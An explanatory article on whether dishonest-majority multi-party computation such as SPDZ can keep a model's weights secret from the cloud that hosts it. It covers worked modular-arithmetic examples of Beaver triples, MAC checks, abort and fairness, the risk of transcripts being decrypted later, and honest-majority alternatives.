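# Can dishonest-majority secure multi-party computation protect model weights from the cloud that hosts them?

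## Who holds the weights, and what multi-party computation promises

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography whose protocols let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs while each learns only the result. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that such protocols exist for any function a computer can evaluate. Organisations have since used them to compute wage statistics from payroll data that employers would not show one another, and to sign transactions with a cryptographic key that never exists in full on any one machine.

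A newer proposal is to use MPC to protect AI models in a similar way. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and knows the architecture, meaning how they fit together, can run the model. A company that runs its model on rented computers ordinarily has to put the weights on them, where the operator could copy them. With MPC, the company could instead split the weights across several machines in pieces that individually reveal nothing, and the machines could run the model without ever putting the weights back together.

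In *STIP* (early 2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues describe a typical case, an in-car assistant they built with the car maker NIO. The model describes video frames from inside the car in words, and the car can use the description to pick music that suits a passenger's expression. The developers could train the model on their own computers but could not serve hundreds of thousands of users from them, so they turned to a third-party cloud.

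The example has three roles. The model owner trained the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The host, here the cloud company, has the machines that run the model. The client sends a prompt (the video frames) and receives the answer. The weights are the owner's secret, and the prompt and its answer are the client's.

The weights and the prompts could each leak to two parties. The host could copy the weights off its machines, and a client could try to extract them through the service. The host or the model's owner could read the prompts. A system may prevent some of these four leaks but not others, and a reader cannot tell which from the usual label in the literature, "private inference".

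### Where the research literature puts the weights

Much of the cryptographic work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, involves only two parties. In *BOLT* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues), they are a client and a service provider that owns and maintains the model. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect the weights from users while the server learns nothing about the users' inputs. In *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the server holds a proprietary model and the client holds an input. In all three papers, the server both owns and hosts the model.

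In BumbleBee, the server keeps its weight matrices unencrypted in memory from start to finish, and the client never sees them. The client and server each hold one random-looking piece, or share, of the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so neither can read those numbers. When a layer multiplies by a weight matrix, the server multiplies its own share directly. The client typically sends its share under homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the server multiplies that by the unencrypted weights too. The two sides then turn the encrypted product into fresh shares for the next step.

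An owner who rented that server from a cloud company would have handed over the model before the first prompt arrived. Anyone with administrator access could copy it without breaking any cryptography. The protocols don't prevent this because they address a different threat. Pang and colleagues describe a choice between users uploading their data to the company and the company storing its model on users' devices. In both cases, the user is the only party outside the company.

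Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, come closer to the owner's problem when they note that weights that took millions of GPU-hours to train now sit on third-party servers, "counting on their pledge". But their protocol again has a user with a prompt and a model provider with the weights, plus a trusted dealer that gives both of them random numbers beforehand. The provider also runs the model outside the protocol in advance, to collect statistics that speed the protocol up, so it needs a machine it can trust with the weights, which an owner on a rented cloud lacks.

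Many experiments in this field use models whose weights are public. Lu and colleagues ran BumbleBee on five models, including LLaMA-7B, with publicly available weights from Hugging Face. This is reasonable for measuring speed, because running time depends on the model's size and architecture, not on whether its weights are secret. In a real deployment of such a model, though, only the prompt would be secret. An owner of secret weights can use these experiments to estimate how long a protocol would take, but not to decide whom to trust with the weights.

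Yuan and colleagues do separate the three roles. They split the old "model owner" into a developer, who owns the weights, and a server, which hosts them. They require that the weights stay hidden from both host and client, and the prompt and answer from both owner and host. Their system, STIP, avoids MPC because of its overhead and disguises the weights by shuffling them. The scheme also covers cases where one party has two roles. A university laboratory that puts its own model on a cloud for its students is owner and client, and a phone that runs a company's model on its user's data is host and client. They fit Apple's Private Cloud Compute into the scheme as well, although there Apple both develops the model and runs the machines, and the aim is to keep users' data from Apple itself. The weights never leave the owner's custody, so they don't need to be hidden from an outside host.

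STIP assumes that the owner and host do not collude by pooling what they know. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if they do, the client's prompt may be exposed. The assumption mainly protects the prompt, because an owner has no reason to help a host steal the owner's own weights. The weights are at risk if the host colludes with a client. Yuan and colleagues discuss this risk as model functionality leakage, in which a cloud that gains a user's capabilities can run the disguised model for itself, even if it never recovers the original weights. They add secure hardware to prevent this.

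With a commercial service, the host can easily form that alliance by signing up as a customer. The owner therefore can't protect the weights by splitting them into two pieces and giving one to the host and one to the client, because a host with a customer account would hold both.

### What a secure protocol guarantees

MPC can keep the weights from the host only if they enter the computation as shares. In the simplest form of secret sharing, the shares are random numbers that add up to the secret, and anyone missing even one of them learns nothing about the secret. In other forms, any t + 1 of the n shares recover the secret, while any t reveal nothing. The owner would split every weight into shares and send one to each of n computing parties, and the client would do the same with the prompt. The parties would then run the model on the shares, exchanging messages as they went. Each would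 send its share of the answer to the client, and only the client could reconstruct the answer.

How well this protects the weights depends on how a dishonest party behaves. A semi-honest party runs the protocol as written but tries to work out secrets from everything it sees. A malicious party may also send false values, stop early or run different code. The systems described so far all assume semi-honest behaviour. Pang and colleagues say they chose this assumption because the parties must already trust each other to some extent, since one of them provides the service, and because semi-honest protocols are much more practical to run.

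Assuming that the host is semi-honest is defensible for a client who deals with a well-known provider. A host that wants to steal the model still counts as semi-honest if it copies the memory of its machines while serving customers properly, so a semi-honest security proof covers that case. But the proof offers no protection if the host could gain more by altering a few messages, and a company willing to steal a model has little reason to follow the protocol unless someone would notice that it hadn't.

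*MD-ML* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for n parties that withstands malicious behaviour, meaning arbitrary cheating, by up to n − 1 of them. The paper tests it on support vector machines and on image classifiers such as ResNet-18, which are far smaller than a language model. Both MD-ML and BumbleBee are proven secure only against a static adversary, which chooses which parties to corrupt before the run begins. An adaptive adversary can corrupt one machine after another during the computation, which is closer to how an intruder in a data centre would behave.

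Cryptographers define "learns only the result" by comparing a protocol with an imaginary service, called the ideal functionality, run by a third party whom everybody trusts completely. The owner would send it the weights and the client would send it the prompt. It would run the model in private, return the answer to the client and tell the host nothing. A real protocol is secure if no adversary can achieve more against it than against the ideal functionality. To prove this, cryptographers show how to produce a convincing imitation of everything the corrupted parties see in a real run, using only those parties' own inputs and outputs. Because the corrupted parties could have produced this imitation themselves, they learn nothing more from the real run.

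A host that controls few enough of the computing parties supplies no secret input and receives no output, so by this definition it learns nothing about the weights beyond what was already public. Some information has to be public because the parties must know which computation they are carrying out. In BumbleBee, the client learns the model's architecture. In BOLT, both sides also know the dimensions of every layer and the numerical scale of its parameters. The protocol therefore doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the model's design secret.

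MPC aims to match what a trusted third party would provide, so it does not hide what the outputs themselves reveal. Take a toy model with a single weight w, which answers a prompt x with the product wx. A client who sends x = 1 gets w back. The trusted third party would have returned the same number, so a protocol that does this is secure by the definition. Pang and colleagues note that leakage through the result is inherent to the ideal functionality, because the result is useless unless somebody sees it. A real model has billions of weights, and one answer does not reveal them all, but the definition does not limit how much many answers together can reveal.

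The third party also would not check what people send it. If an owner submits a cheaper model than the one it advertised, the client gets correctly computed output from that cheaper model.

### How many parties may be corrupt

The guarantee holds as long as the adversary controls at most t of the n parties, where t is called the corruption threshold. In an honest-majority setting the adversary controls fewer than half of the parties, and in a dishonest-majority setting it may control half or more. Long-established results show that the highest possible t depends on whether secrecy may rest on unproven mathematical assumptions and whether the computation must be guaranteed to finish.

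*How to Play any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gave a general method for producing protocols that leak nothing, provided that most of the players are honest. The method relies on a hardness assumption, a belief that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a feasible time. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) gave protocols that need no such assumption. Their secrecy is unconditional, which means that even an adversary with unlimited computing power learns nothing, because the messages it sees do not contain the information.

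This required lower thresholds of fewer than n/2 semi-honest parties or fewer than n/3 malicious ones, and Ben-Or and colleagues proved that neither bound can be raised in their model. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached essentially the same results, but their protocols have a very small probability of error, while those of Ben-Or and colleagues have none.

In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, raised the threshold for malicious parties to anything below n/2, still with unconditional secrecy. They got past the earlier bound by adding a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to receive the same message, and allowing the protocol to fail with a small probability. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* later showed that one of the protocol's components was not secure against an adaptive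 adversary, contrary to what people had believed, and supplied replacements.

For thresholds of one half and above, the usual reference is again the 1987 work, but its abstract covers only an honest majority. Goldreich's 2003 note on *How to Play any Mental Game* adds the case in which all parties are semi-honest. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, the summary by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, covers a malicious majority. There the adversary may control half of the parties or more, provided it is allowed to suspend the run, in which case the honest parties detect who cheated. The hardness assumption is that trapdoor permutations exist, which are functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse.

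| Malicious parties tolerated | Out of 7 | What secrecy rests on | Is output guaranteed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n/3 | 2 | Unconditional; needs private channels between parties | Yes | Ben-Or and colleagues; Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård |
| Fewer than n/2 | 3 | Unconditional; needs private channels and broadcast, with a small chance of error | Yes | Rabin and Ben-Or |
| Up to n − 1 | 6 | Hardness assumption (trapdoor permutations) | No, cheaters can stop the run | Goldreich and colleagues |

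Output can be guaranteed only if fewer than half the parties are corrupt. If t corrupt parties must not be able to recover a secret by themselves, recovery has to take at least t + 1 shares. If the computation must also finish when those t parties stop responding, the remaining n − t shares have to be enough. So n − t ≥ t + 1, which means t < n/2. When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, a designer has to give up either secrecy or guaranteed completion, and the protocols that tolerate all but one party being corrupt give up guaranteed completion. Cryptographers call this security with abort, meaning that cheating can stop the run but cannot reveal secrets or pass off a false result. This seems the right choice for an owner who fears theft, because the host could interrupt the service anyway by switching off its machines.

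A similarly small example shows why a hardness assumption is needed when half or more of the parties may collude. Two parties each hold one bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. Cryptography lets them find out and learn nothing else. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that without cryptography every protocol for this task leaks something, and the argument extends to any number of parties when half of them may collude. The difference between the table's rows is smaller in deployment than it appears, because the unconditional results assume private channels, and parties on an ordinary network would get those from encryption, which normally rests on its own hardness assumption.

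With n = 2, an honest majority would require that neither party be corrupt, so every two-party protocol, including BOLT and BumbleBee, is a dishonest-majority protocol with t = 1. Each side keeps its secret even if the other party is corrupt, though in BOLT and BumbleBee only if that party is semi-honest, meaning it still follows the protocol. This is attractive to a model owner who runs the server. If a cloud company runs it instead, the adversary controls the owner's side, and the only honest party left is the client, who never had the weights.

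No row of the table reaches t = n, because an adversary who controls every party has all the shares and can combine them as the owner could, and no honest party is left for a proof to protect. Parties are counted by who controls them, so seven servers under one administrator are a single party, and the 6 in the last row does not apply to them.

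## The case for dishonest-majority protocols: one honest party is enough

Suppose an owner splits a model's weights among seven parties and six of them collude. The six pool their shares and every message they see, and they send false messages wherever that might help. If the protocol tolerates a malicious dishonest majority, they still learn nothing about the weights. The owner needs only one of the seven parties to be honest, and doesn't need to know which one.

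To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose each of three parties has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. An honest-majority protocol fails if at least two are corrupt, which has a probability of about 10%. A dishonest-majority protocol fails only if all three are, which has a probability of 0.8%, and adding a fourth party would lower that to 0.16%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which would be hard to defend for machines in one company's cloud.

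The standard protocol of this kind is SPDZ (pronounced "speeds"), from 2012. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, proved it secure against up to n − 1 malicious parties out of n. Many later protocols, including MD-ML, have the same two-phase structure. In the preprocessing phase, before anyone knows the prompt, the parties produce a stock of random numbers that are related in useful ways. In the online phase, they use up that stock to run the model, with arithmetic that takes little compute and no encryption except on the links between them.

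### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

A small example shows how the online phase works. Three parties compute modulo 101, meaning they divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder, so 209 becomes 7 and −5 becomes 96. The owner's secret is a single weight, w = 7, which is multiplied by an activation, x = 5, a number from the model's previous layer. The owner splits the weight into the shares 40, 93 and 76, which add up to 209, or 7 modulo 101. The activation has the shares 60, 22 and 24.

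Addition needs no communication. Each party adds its own two shares, giving 100, 14 and 100. These sum to 214, which reduces to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Multiplying by a public number also needs no communication, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because if each party multiplies its own shares, the results don't add up to the product of the secrets. SPDZ uses a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. The preprocessing phase gives the parties shares of a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c. Here a = 12, b = 30 and c = 57, since 12 × 30 = 360 leaves the remainder 57. Each party knows only its own shares of these three numbers, not the numbers themselves.

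The parties then open two values, w − a and x − b. To open a value, each party announces its share and everyone adds up the announcements. The opened values are 7 − 12 = 96 and 5 − 30 = 76. Call them d and e. Since w = a + d and x = b + e, the product that the parties want is

wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Every party now knows d and e, so the right-hand side contains only public numbers, shared secrets, and shared secrets multiplied by public numbers. Each party can therefore compute its share of the product on its own, and party 1 also adds the public term d·e. The four terms add up to 57 + 52 + 3 + 24 = 136, which is 35 modulo 101, or 7 × 5.

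| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 101 | Who knows the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 40 | 93 | 76 | 7 | The owner |
| Activation x | 60 | 22 | 24 | 5 | Nobody |
| a | 50 | 31 | 32 | 12 | Nobody |
| b | 81 | 17 | 33 | 30 | Nobody |
| c = ab | 9 | 70 | 79 | 57 | Nobody |
| d = w − a | 91 | 62 | 44 | 96 | Everyone |
| e = x − b | 80 | 5 | 92 | 76 | Everyone |
| Product wx | 95 | 18 | 23 | 35 | Nobody, unless the parties open it |

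If parties 2 and 3 pool their shares of the weight, they get 93 + 76 = 169, which leaves 68 after subtracting 101. The weight is 68 plus party 1's share, which they lack, minus 101 if the total is over 100. If that share is 40, the weight is 7, and if it is 41, the weight is 8. Party 1's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so 68 fits every possible weight equally well.

They also know that w − a = 96. But they hold only two of the three shares of a, so every weight they might guess is consistent with some value of a (12 for a weight of 7, 13 for a weight of 8). This secrecy is unconditional, and the same argument applies when six of seven parties collude.

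Each triple can safely be used for only one multiplication. If the parties masked another weight, say 20, with the same a, they would open 20 − 12 = 8. Anyone could then subtract the 96 opened earlier from 8, modulo 101, and get 13, the difference between the two weights.

A neural network mostly multiplies weights by activations and adds the results, so this procedure covers most of its computation. For the remaining steps, such as checking whether a number is negative, the parties also open values masked with random numbers. Real systems use a far larger modulus than 101 and represent fractions as scaled whole numbers.

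### Why a thief would send false messages

So far in the example, parties 2 and 3 have announced the right numbers. Suppose party 3 announces 93 instead of 92 as its part of x − b. Everyone then works with e = 77 instead of 76, and the formula gives 42 instead of 35.

The error is 7, the same as the weight. Adding 1 to e has the same effect as adding 1 to the activation, so the parties have computed 7 × 6. Anyone who sees both the correct and the false result can subtract one from the other to get the weight. A host that is also a customer of the service could see both.

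In this toy model, a customer could do the same honestly by asking for 7 × 6. In a real model, customers choose only the prompt and cannot set an activation deep inside the network to a chosen value, whereas a cheating party could shift any activation in any layer. A cheating host could therefore get outputs that the service never meant to provide. Later layers and rounding would blur the effect on the answer, but less so if the host tampered near the end of the network.

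The host might not even need to see the answers. If the weight is 0, adding 1 to the activation changes nothing, and the client gets a correct result. If the client complains about a wrong answer or asks to rerun the prompt, the host learns that the weight is not 0.

So an owner who cares about secrecy but not about wrong answers still needs protection against malicious parties, because a semi-honest proof does not cover a host that changes a 92 to a 93.

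### Message authentication codes and the check before output

SPDZ prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a tag computed from a value and a secret key, and without the key it is hard to produce the right tag for a different value. In SPDZ, the tag is the value times a key α. No party knows α, but each holds a share of it, along with a share of the tag for every secret value.

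Let α be 23. The correct tag for e = 76 is 23 × 76, which is 31 modulo 101. The parties never have to compute this product, because tags add and subtract just as the values do. Each party subtracts its share of b's tag from its share of x's tag, and the results are shares of 31. If party 3's false announcement turns 76 into 77, the tag should be 54, but the shares still add up to 31. To hide the change, party 3 would have to add α, which is 23, to its share of the tag. It doesn't know α, so it has to guess, and it has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a 64-bit prime as the modulus, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

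*Semi-Homomorphic Encryption and Multiparty Computation*, by Bendlin, Damgård and colleagues, describes SPDZ's predecessor, which put tags on the shares instead of on the value. Every party had its own key, so each of the n shares needed n tags. SPDZ uses one tag per value, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of parties.

The parties need the single shared key α to check a tag, but anyone who knows α can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues solved this by leaving the opened values unchecked until the computation is over. The parties then combine all of those values into one, using random coefficients, and combine their tag shares in the same way. Each party commits to its result, which fixes the number without revealing it. The parties reveal α and check the tag only after everyone has committed, when it is too late for a cheater to use the key.

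The parties open the answer only if the check succeeds. This order is essential to keeping the weights secret, because the 42 in the example would leak information about them as soon as a dishonest client saw it. With the check in place, party 3's tampering makes the protocol abort without giving an answer. The answer has its own tag, so a party can't falsify it at the last step either.

Revealing α would make the tags on the weights useless, which is a problem for a model owner who needs the same weights for the next prompt. Later versions of SPDZ keep α secret. Each party multiplies its share of α by the opened value, subtracts the product from its share of the tag, and commits to the difference. If nobody has cheated, the differences add up to zero.

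The scheme as described needs a prime modulus. Ordinary processors compute modulo a power of two, because they drop whatever doesn't fit into 64 bits, and the tags are weaker with such a modulus. For example, if the modulus is 16 and a cheater adds 8 to an opened value, the tag should change by 8α. That change is 0 modulo 16 whenever α is even, so the cheater goes undetected half the time without changing the tag.

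Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018), in *SPDZ2k*, found tags that work for arithmetic modulo a power of two. To protect k-bit numbers, the parties compute with k + s bits and rely only on the lowest k. An error in those k bits then changes the tag by an amount that depends on about s bits of the key, all of which a cheater would have to guess. In MD-ML, Yuan and colleagues adopt this variant because this arithmetic runs faster on today's processors and makes it easier to round and compare numbers, which neural networks do constantly.

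### Where the triples come from

The parties need a hardness assumption to make the triples, but not to run the online phase afterwards, provided the links between them are private. The assumption is unavoidable because if the parties could make triples with unconditional security, they could then compute anything with the same security, which Ben-Or and colleagues showed to be impossible when half of the parties may collude.

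In the example, the product of a and b is (50 + 31 + 32) × (81 + 17 + 33). Party 1 can compute 50 × 81 alone because it holds both numbers. But the expansion also contains 50 × 17. Party 1 holds the 50 and party 2 holds the 17, and neither may show its number to the other.

SPDZ itself uses homomorphic encryption. All parties share one public key, and the matching secret key exists only in shares, so decrypting anything requires every party. Each party picks its shares of a and b at random, encrypts them and broadcasts the ciphertexts, along with a proof that they are well formed. Anyone can then add up the ciphertexts for a and those for b, and multiply the two sums to get an encryption of c. To turn this into shares, each party contributes an encrypted random mask, and together they decrypt c plus all the masks. Party 1's share of c is that total minus its own mask, and every other party's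 share is the negative of its own mask.

A malicious party can distort this decryption by an amount of its choosing, so that c is no longer the product of a and b. The parties therefore check each triple against a second one, which is used up in the process. The check uses a random multiplier that nobody could predict, and the parties abort if it fails. Damgård and colleagues assume that the key pair already exists, with its secret key in shares. They suggest that the parties could create it by running a slower general-purpose protocol once. An owner should look at this step closely, because anyone who generated the key alone could read every triple.

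Another method uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. To multiply party 1's 50 by party 2's 17, for each binary digit of 17, party 1 offers a new random number and that number plus 50 times the digit's place value. Party 2 takes the random number alone if the digit is 0 and the other message if it is 1. The messages party 2 takes add up to 50 × 17 plus all the random numbers. Party 1 knows the random numbers, so the two parties hold shares of the product. Cramer and colleagues used oblivious transfer for SPDZ2k, and *Overdrive2k* (Orsini, Smart and Vercauteren, 2019) replaced it with homomorphic encryption to make the preprocessing more efficient.

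More recent protocols use pseudorandom correlation generators. The parties run a short protocol that gives each of them a small seed, and each expands its seed on its own machine into a long list of numbers correlated with the others' lists. *Dishonest Majority Multiparty Computation over Matrix Rings* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) builds on a tool of this kind to create a version of SPDZ that treats a whole matrix as one secret. This suits neural networks and reduces the communication needed for matrix multiplication.

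### What a recorded transcript could give away later

These methods rest on different assumptions, and an owner has to consider what happens if one of them fails years after the model ran. In SPDZ, breaking the encryption would expose the weights even then. The parties broadcast encryptions of their shares of a, so each party can keep a copy, and each also knows the opened value w − a = 96. Someone who has these messages and later breaks the encryption can read the shares 50, 31 and 32, add them to get a = 12, and add 12 to 96 to get the weight, 7 (all modulo 101). The host receives the messages as a party to the protocol, so it wouldn't have to intercept them.

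The same transcript covers every weight in the model, and the owner can't take it back. New keys and new shares would protect only later runs. Forged tags are a danger only while the protocol is running, since nobody can change an answer that the client already has. A break after the run would therefore expose the weights the owner wanted to protect, without affecting the correctness of old answers.

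The security of SPDZ's encryption depends on polynomial learning with errors being hard to solve. This problem belongs to the same family as Ring-LWE, which involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra algebraic symmetry. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially with the problem's size. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the problem no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

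How slow the algorithm is depends on the parameters. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, estimates that attacking even the weakest current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The panel found that the algorithm's advantage lies in how the number of operations grows with the degree of the ring, a measure of the size of each structured block. Standard encryption uses degrees of 256 to 1,024 (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

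SPDZ needs much larger rings. Damgård and colleagues pack about 12,000 numbers into one ciphertext, so the degree must be at least that high. This is a reason to re-examine such parameters, but it doesn't mean they are close to being broken. The attack's total computation also rises with the degree, CIRG's estimate was for the standards, not this type of encryption, and the algorithm applies only to rings whose degree is a power of two, while SPDZ can use other rings. But CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential.

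An owner who wants to hedge could use encryption built on unstructured lattices, though it is less efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for their security. Bendlin and colleagues had already shown that encryption suitable for their preprocessing can be based on lattices, factoring or the subset sum problem.

Factoring now looks like a riskier assumption than lattices. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which cryptography. The new post-quantum standards are not affected. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as advising people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. RSA relies on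 the difficulty of factoring, and many implementations of oblivious transfer start from elliptic curves, so an owner who moves away from lattices could end up less secure.

Security also depends on the links between the parties. If the owner sends each party its shares of the weights over an ordinary encrypted connection, six colluding parties out of seven lack only what went over the seventh link. They could record that traffic and wait until they can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency warned in the advisory that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Post-quantum encryption is an easy fix for this weakness. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already uses one of the post-quantum standards, usually together with an older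 method.

How much this should worry an owner depends on how long the weights have to stay secret. A model that leads the field today may have little commercial value in ten years, in which case its owner would lose little from a break then. A break would matter more if someone could still use the model to do serious harm.

### What a party gains by stopping

SPDZ guarantees only security with abort, so any party can halt the computation by withholding its share. In some applications that is a serious flaw. Suppose the three parties in the example open their shares of the product, 95, 18 and 23, so that all of them can learn it. Party 3 could wait for the 95 and the 18, work out that the product is 35, and then withhold its own 23 so that the others don't learn the result.

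A protocol is fair if either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that fairness is impossible in general without an honest majority. He considered two parties who try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At every stage, each party has a provisional result that it would use if the other went silent. These results are unrelated at the start and agree at the end, so at some point one party must know more about the outcome than the other. That party can bias the coin by stopping when it dislikes what it sees. In a protocol with r rounds, one of the two can always bias the coin by an amount on the order of 1/r. The proof extends to larger groups in which half may be corrupt, since the group can be split into two camps that act as the two parties. Some functions do have fair protocols, but no method works for every function.

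Unfairness does little harm for a hosted model. Only the client receives the answer, so the host can't take it and quit before the client gets it. A host that is also a customer could stop the protocol after getting the answer to its own prompt, but it would have received that answer anyway.

When SPDZ aborts, the cheater learns only that it cheated. The check fails because party 3 changed an opened value, and it fails in the same way for every possible weight, apart from the tiny chance of a lucky guess. In the unprotected protocol, whether the client noticed a wrong answer depended on whether the weight was 0. After an abort, the parties must start again with fresh triples, because masking new values with old triples would reveal differences, as it did with the weights 7 and 20.

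A host that aborts thus denies service but gains no weights. Denial of service is still harmful, and adding parties makes it more likely. If each party has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier calculation, three parties have a 0.8% chance of losing the weights but a 49% chance that at least one of them is corrupt and can stop the service at any time. With four parties, the latter rises to 59%. An honest party that loses power also stops the service. The owner of a commercial service might come under pressure to switch to a weaker protocol to keep customers, and a host could abort to try to force that switch.

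### Finding out who cheated

SPDZ's check does not identify the party that cheated, so the owner cannot tell which one to replace. In the example, the parties would find that the tag was off by 23, but any of them could have caused that. Damgård and colleagues note that identifying the cheater is possible, but they did not know how to do it without losing the efficiency they had gained.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that identifies the cheater and continues without restarting. Every server holds commitments to all the other servers' shares. The servers can do arithmetic on these commitments, so they can update them during the computation and check each announcement against the sender's commitment. If party 3 announced 93 instead of 92, the mismatch would identify party 3 as the cheater.

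The remaining servers need the cheater's share to carry on, so each server also holds encryptions of everyone's shares, and an outside party keeps the decryption keys. When a server accuses another, the outside party checks the accusation against the commitment. If the accusation is justified, the outside party releases the accused server's key, and the others decrypt the missing share and continue.

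This guarantees an answer as long as no more than n − 2 of the n servers are malicious, while secrecy needs only one honest server. An example with three parties shows why the requirements differ. If parties 2 and 3 both cheated and the third party released both keys, party 1 could add 93 and 76 to its own 40 and read the weight, so the protocol aborts before that happens. Naming cheaters is slow. The commitment scheme that Wang and colleagues build on takes about 20 times as long as a standard implementation of SPDZ with two servers. They tested the protocol only on simple models without the usual nonlinear steps.

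The third party is also a new point of attack. It must follow the protocol and must not collude with any server, because its keys and the ciphertexts collected by one server are enough to decrypt all the shares. Wang and colleagues suggest that the client could be the third party, which makes sense in their setting because the secret is the client's own data. It would be a mistake when the weights are the secret, because the host could open a customer account and then hold both the keys and the ciphertexts. The owner is a better choice because it already knows the weights. But it would have to stay available while the model runs, and if the same keys covered the client's prompt, the owner and a single server could together decrypt the prompt.

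## The case for honest-majority and helper-assisted protocols

The slow part of SPDZ is making triples, because the parties must multiply numbers that they must keep secret from one another. This difficulty disappears if some party may hold both numbers, which a designer can allow by assuming that most parties are honest or that a particular outsider will not collude with anyone. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, put the efficiency gap between maliciously secure dishonest-majority protocols and honest-majority ones at about a factor of ten.

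### Two shares for each server

In replicated secret sharing, the owner splits the weight 7 into the same shares as before, 40, 93 and 76, but gives two of them to each of three servers. A single server still learns nothing, because it lacks one share. The activation 5 is shared the same way, as 60, 22 and 24.

The product of the two sums has nine terms, and for every term some server holds both factors:

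| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the weight | 40, 93 | 93, 76 | 76, 40 |
| Shares of the activation | 60, 22 | 22, 24 | 24, 60 |
| Terms the server computes | 40×60 + 93×60 + 40×22 | 93×22 + 76×22 + 93×24 | 76×24 + 40×24 + 76×60 |
| Result modulo 101 | 73 | 92 | 72 |

The results add up to 237, which is 35 modulo 101, or 7 × 5. Each server now has one share of the product and needs a second before the next multiplication, so each adds a random mask to its result and sends it to one neighbour. Without the mask, the neighbour would learn something about shares it doesn't hold. The three masks add up to zero, so the total is still 35, and the servers can generate them from random seeds exchanged at the start.

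Each server therefore sends one short message per multiplication and uses no triple. A neural network adds up thousands of products for each activation, and this sum also requires only one short message from each server, because each server adds its own terms before sending anything. MD-ML also keeps the traffic for such a sum constant, but only in its online phase, after heavy preprocessing.

### Shamir sharing for larger groups

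Replicated sharing suits three or four servers. With 21 servers, any ten of which may collude, the owner would have to split each weight into 352,716 shares. Shamir's scheme needs only one share per server, however many servers there are.

With three servers, the owner hides the weight as the height of a straight line at zero. For a weight of 7, the owner could use the line 7 + 20X and give the servers its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 27, 47 and 67. A single server cannot learn the weight from its point, because a line through that point can have any height at zero. Two points determine the line and so reveal the weight. To hide the weight from any t colluding servers, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree t, which allows any t + 1 points to recover the weight.

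To multiply two shared values, each server multiplies its own shares of them. If the activation is 5, shared using the line 5 + 10X, its shares are 15, 25 and 35, and the three products are 1, 64 and 22 modulo 101. These lie on a degree-2 curve whose value at zero is 35, the product of the two secrets, and recovering it takes all three points. In general, the product of two polynomials of degree t has degree 2t and takes 2t + 1 points to recover. With n servers, there are enough points only if t is less than n/2, so the method needs an honest majority.

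Another multiplication would raise the degree again, so the servers first reduce it to t. They share a random number r twice, once with a polynomial of degree t and once with a polynomial of degree 2t. Each server adds its degree-2t share of r to its product and sends the sum to one designated server, which recovers 35 + r and shares that number with degree t. Each server then subtracts its degree-t share of r from its new share. The average traffic per server barely changes as the group grows. The servers can make r by combining random numbers that each of them shared, which takes no encryption beyond the private links. *Scalable Multi-Party Computation Protocols for Machine Learning in the Honest-Majority Setting* (Liu, Xie and Yu, 2024) uses this procedure in a machine-learning system for any number of semi-honest servers.

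### Keeping the service running

The duplication that makes multiplication efficient also protects the service against failures. Any two of the three replicated servers together hold all the shares, so nothing is lost if the third fails. With seven servers and a threshold of three, any four can recover a Shamir-shared value.

Some honest-majority protocols guarantee an answer even when a server cheats. With four servers, at most one of them corrupt, each share can be stored on three. When the fourth needs that share, it can ask all three and accept the value that at least two of them send.

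Under the earlier one-in-five assumption, requiring two corrupt servers to stop the service instead of one cuts the risk of an outage from 49% to 10%. But the risk that the weights are stolen rises from 0.8% to 10%. An owner who fears outages more than theft might accept that trade-off.

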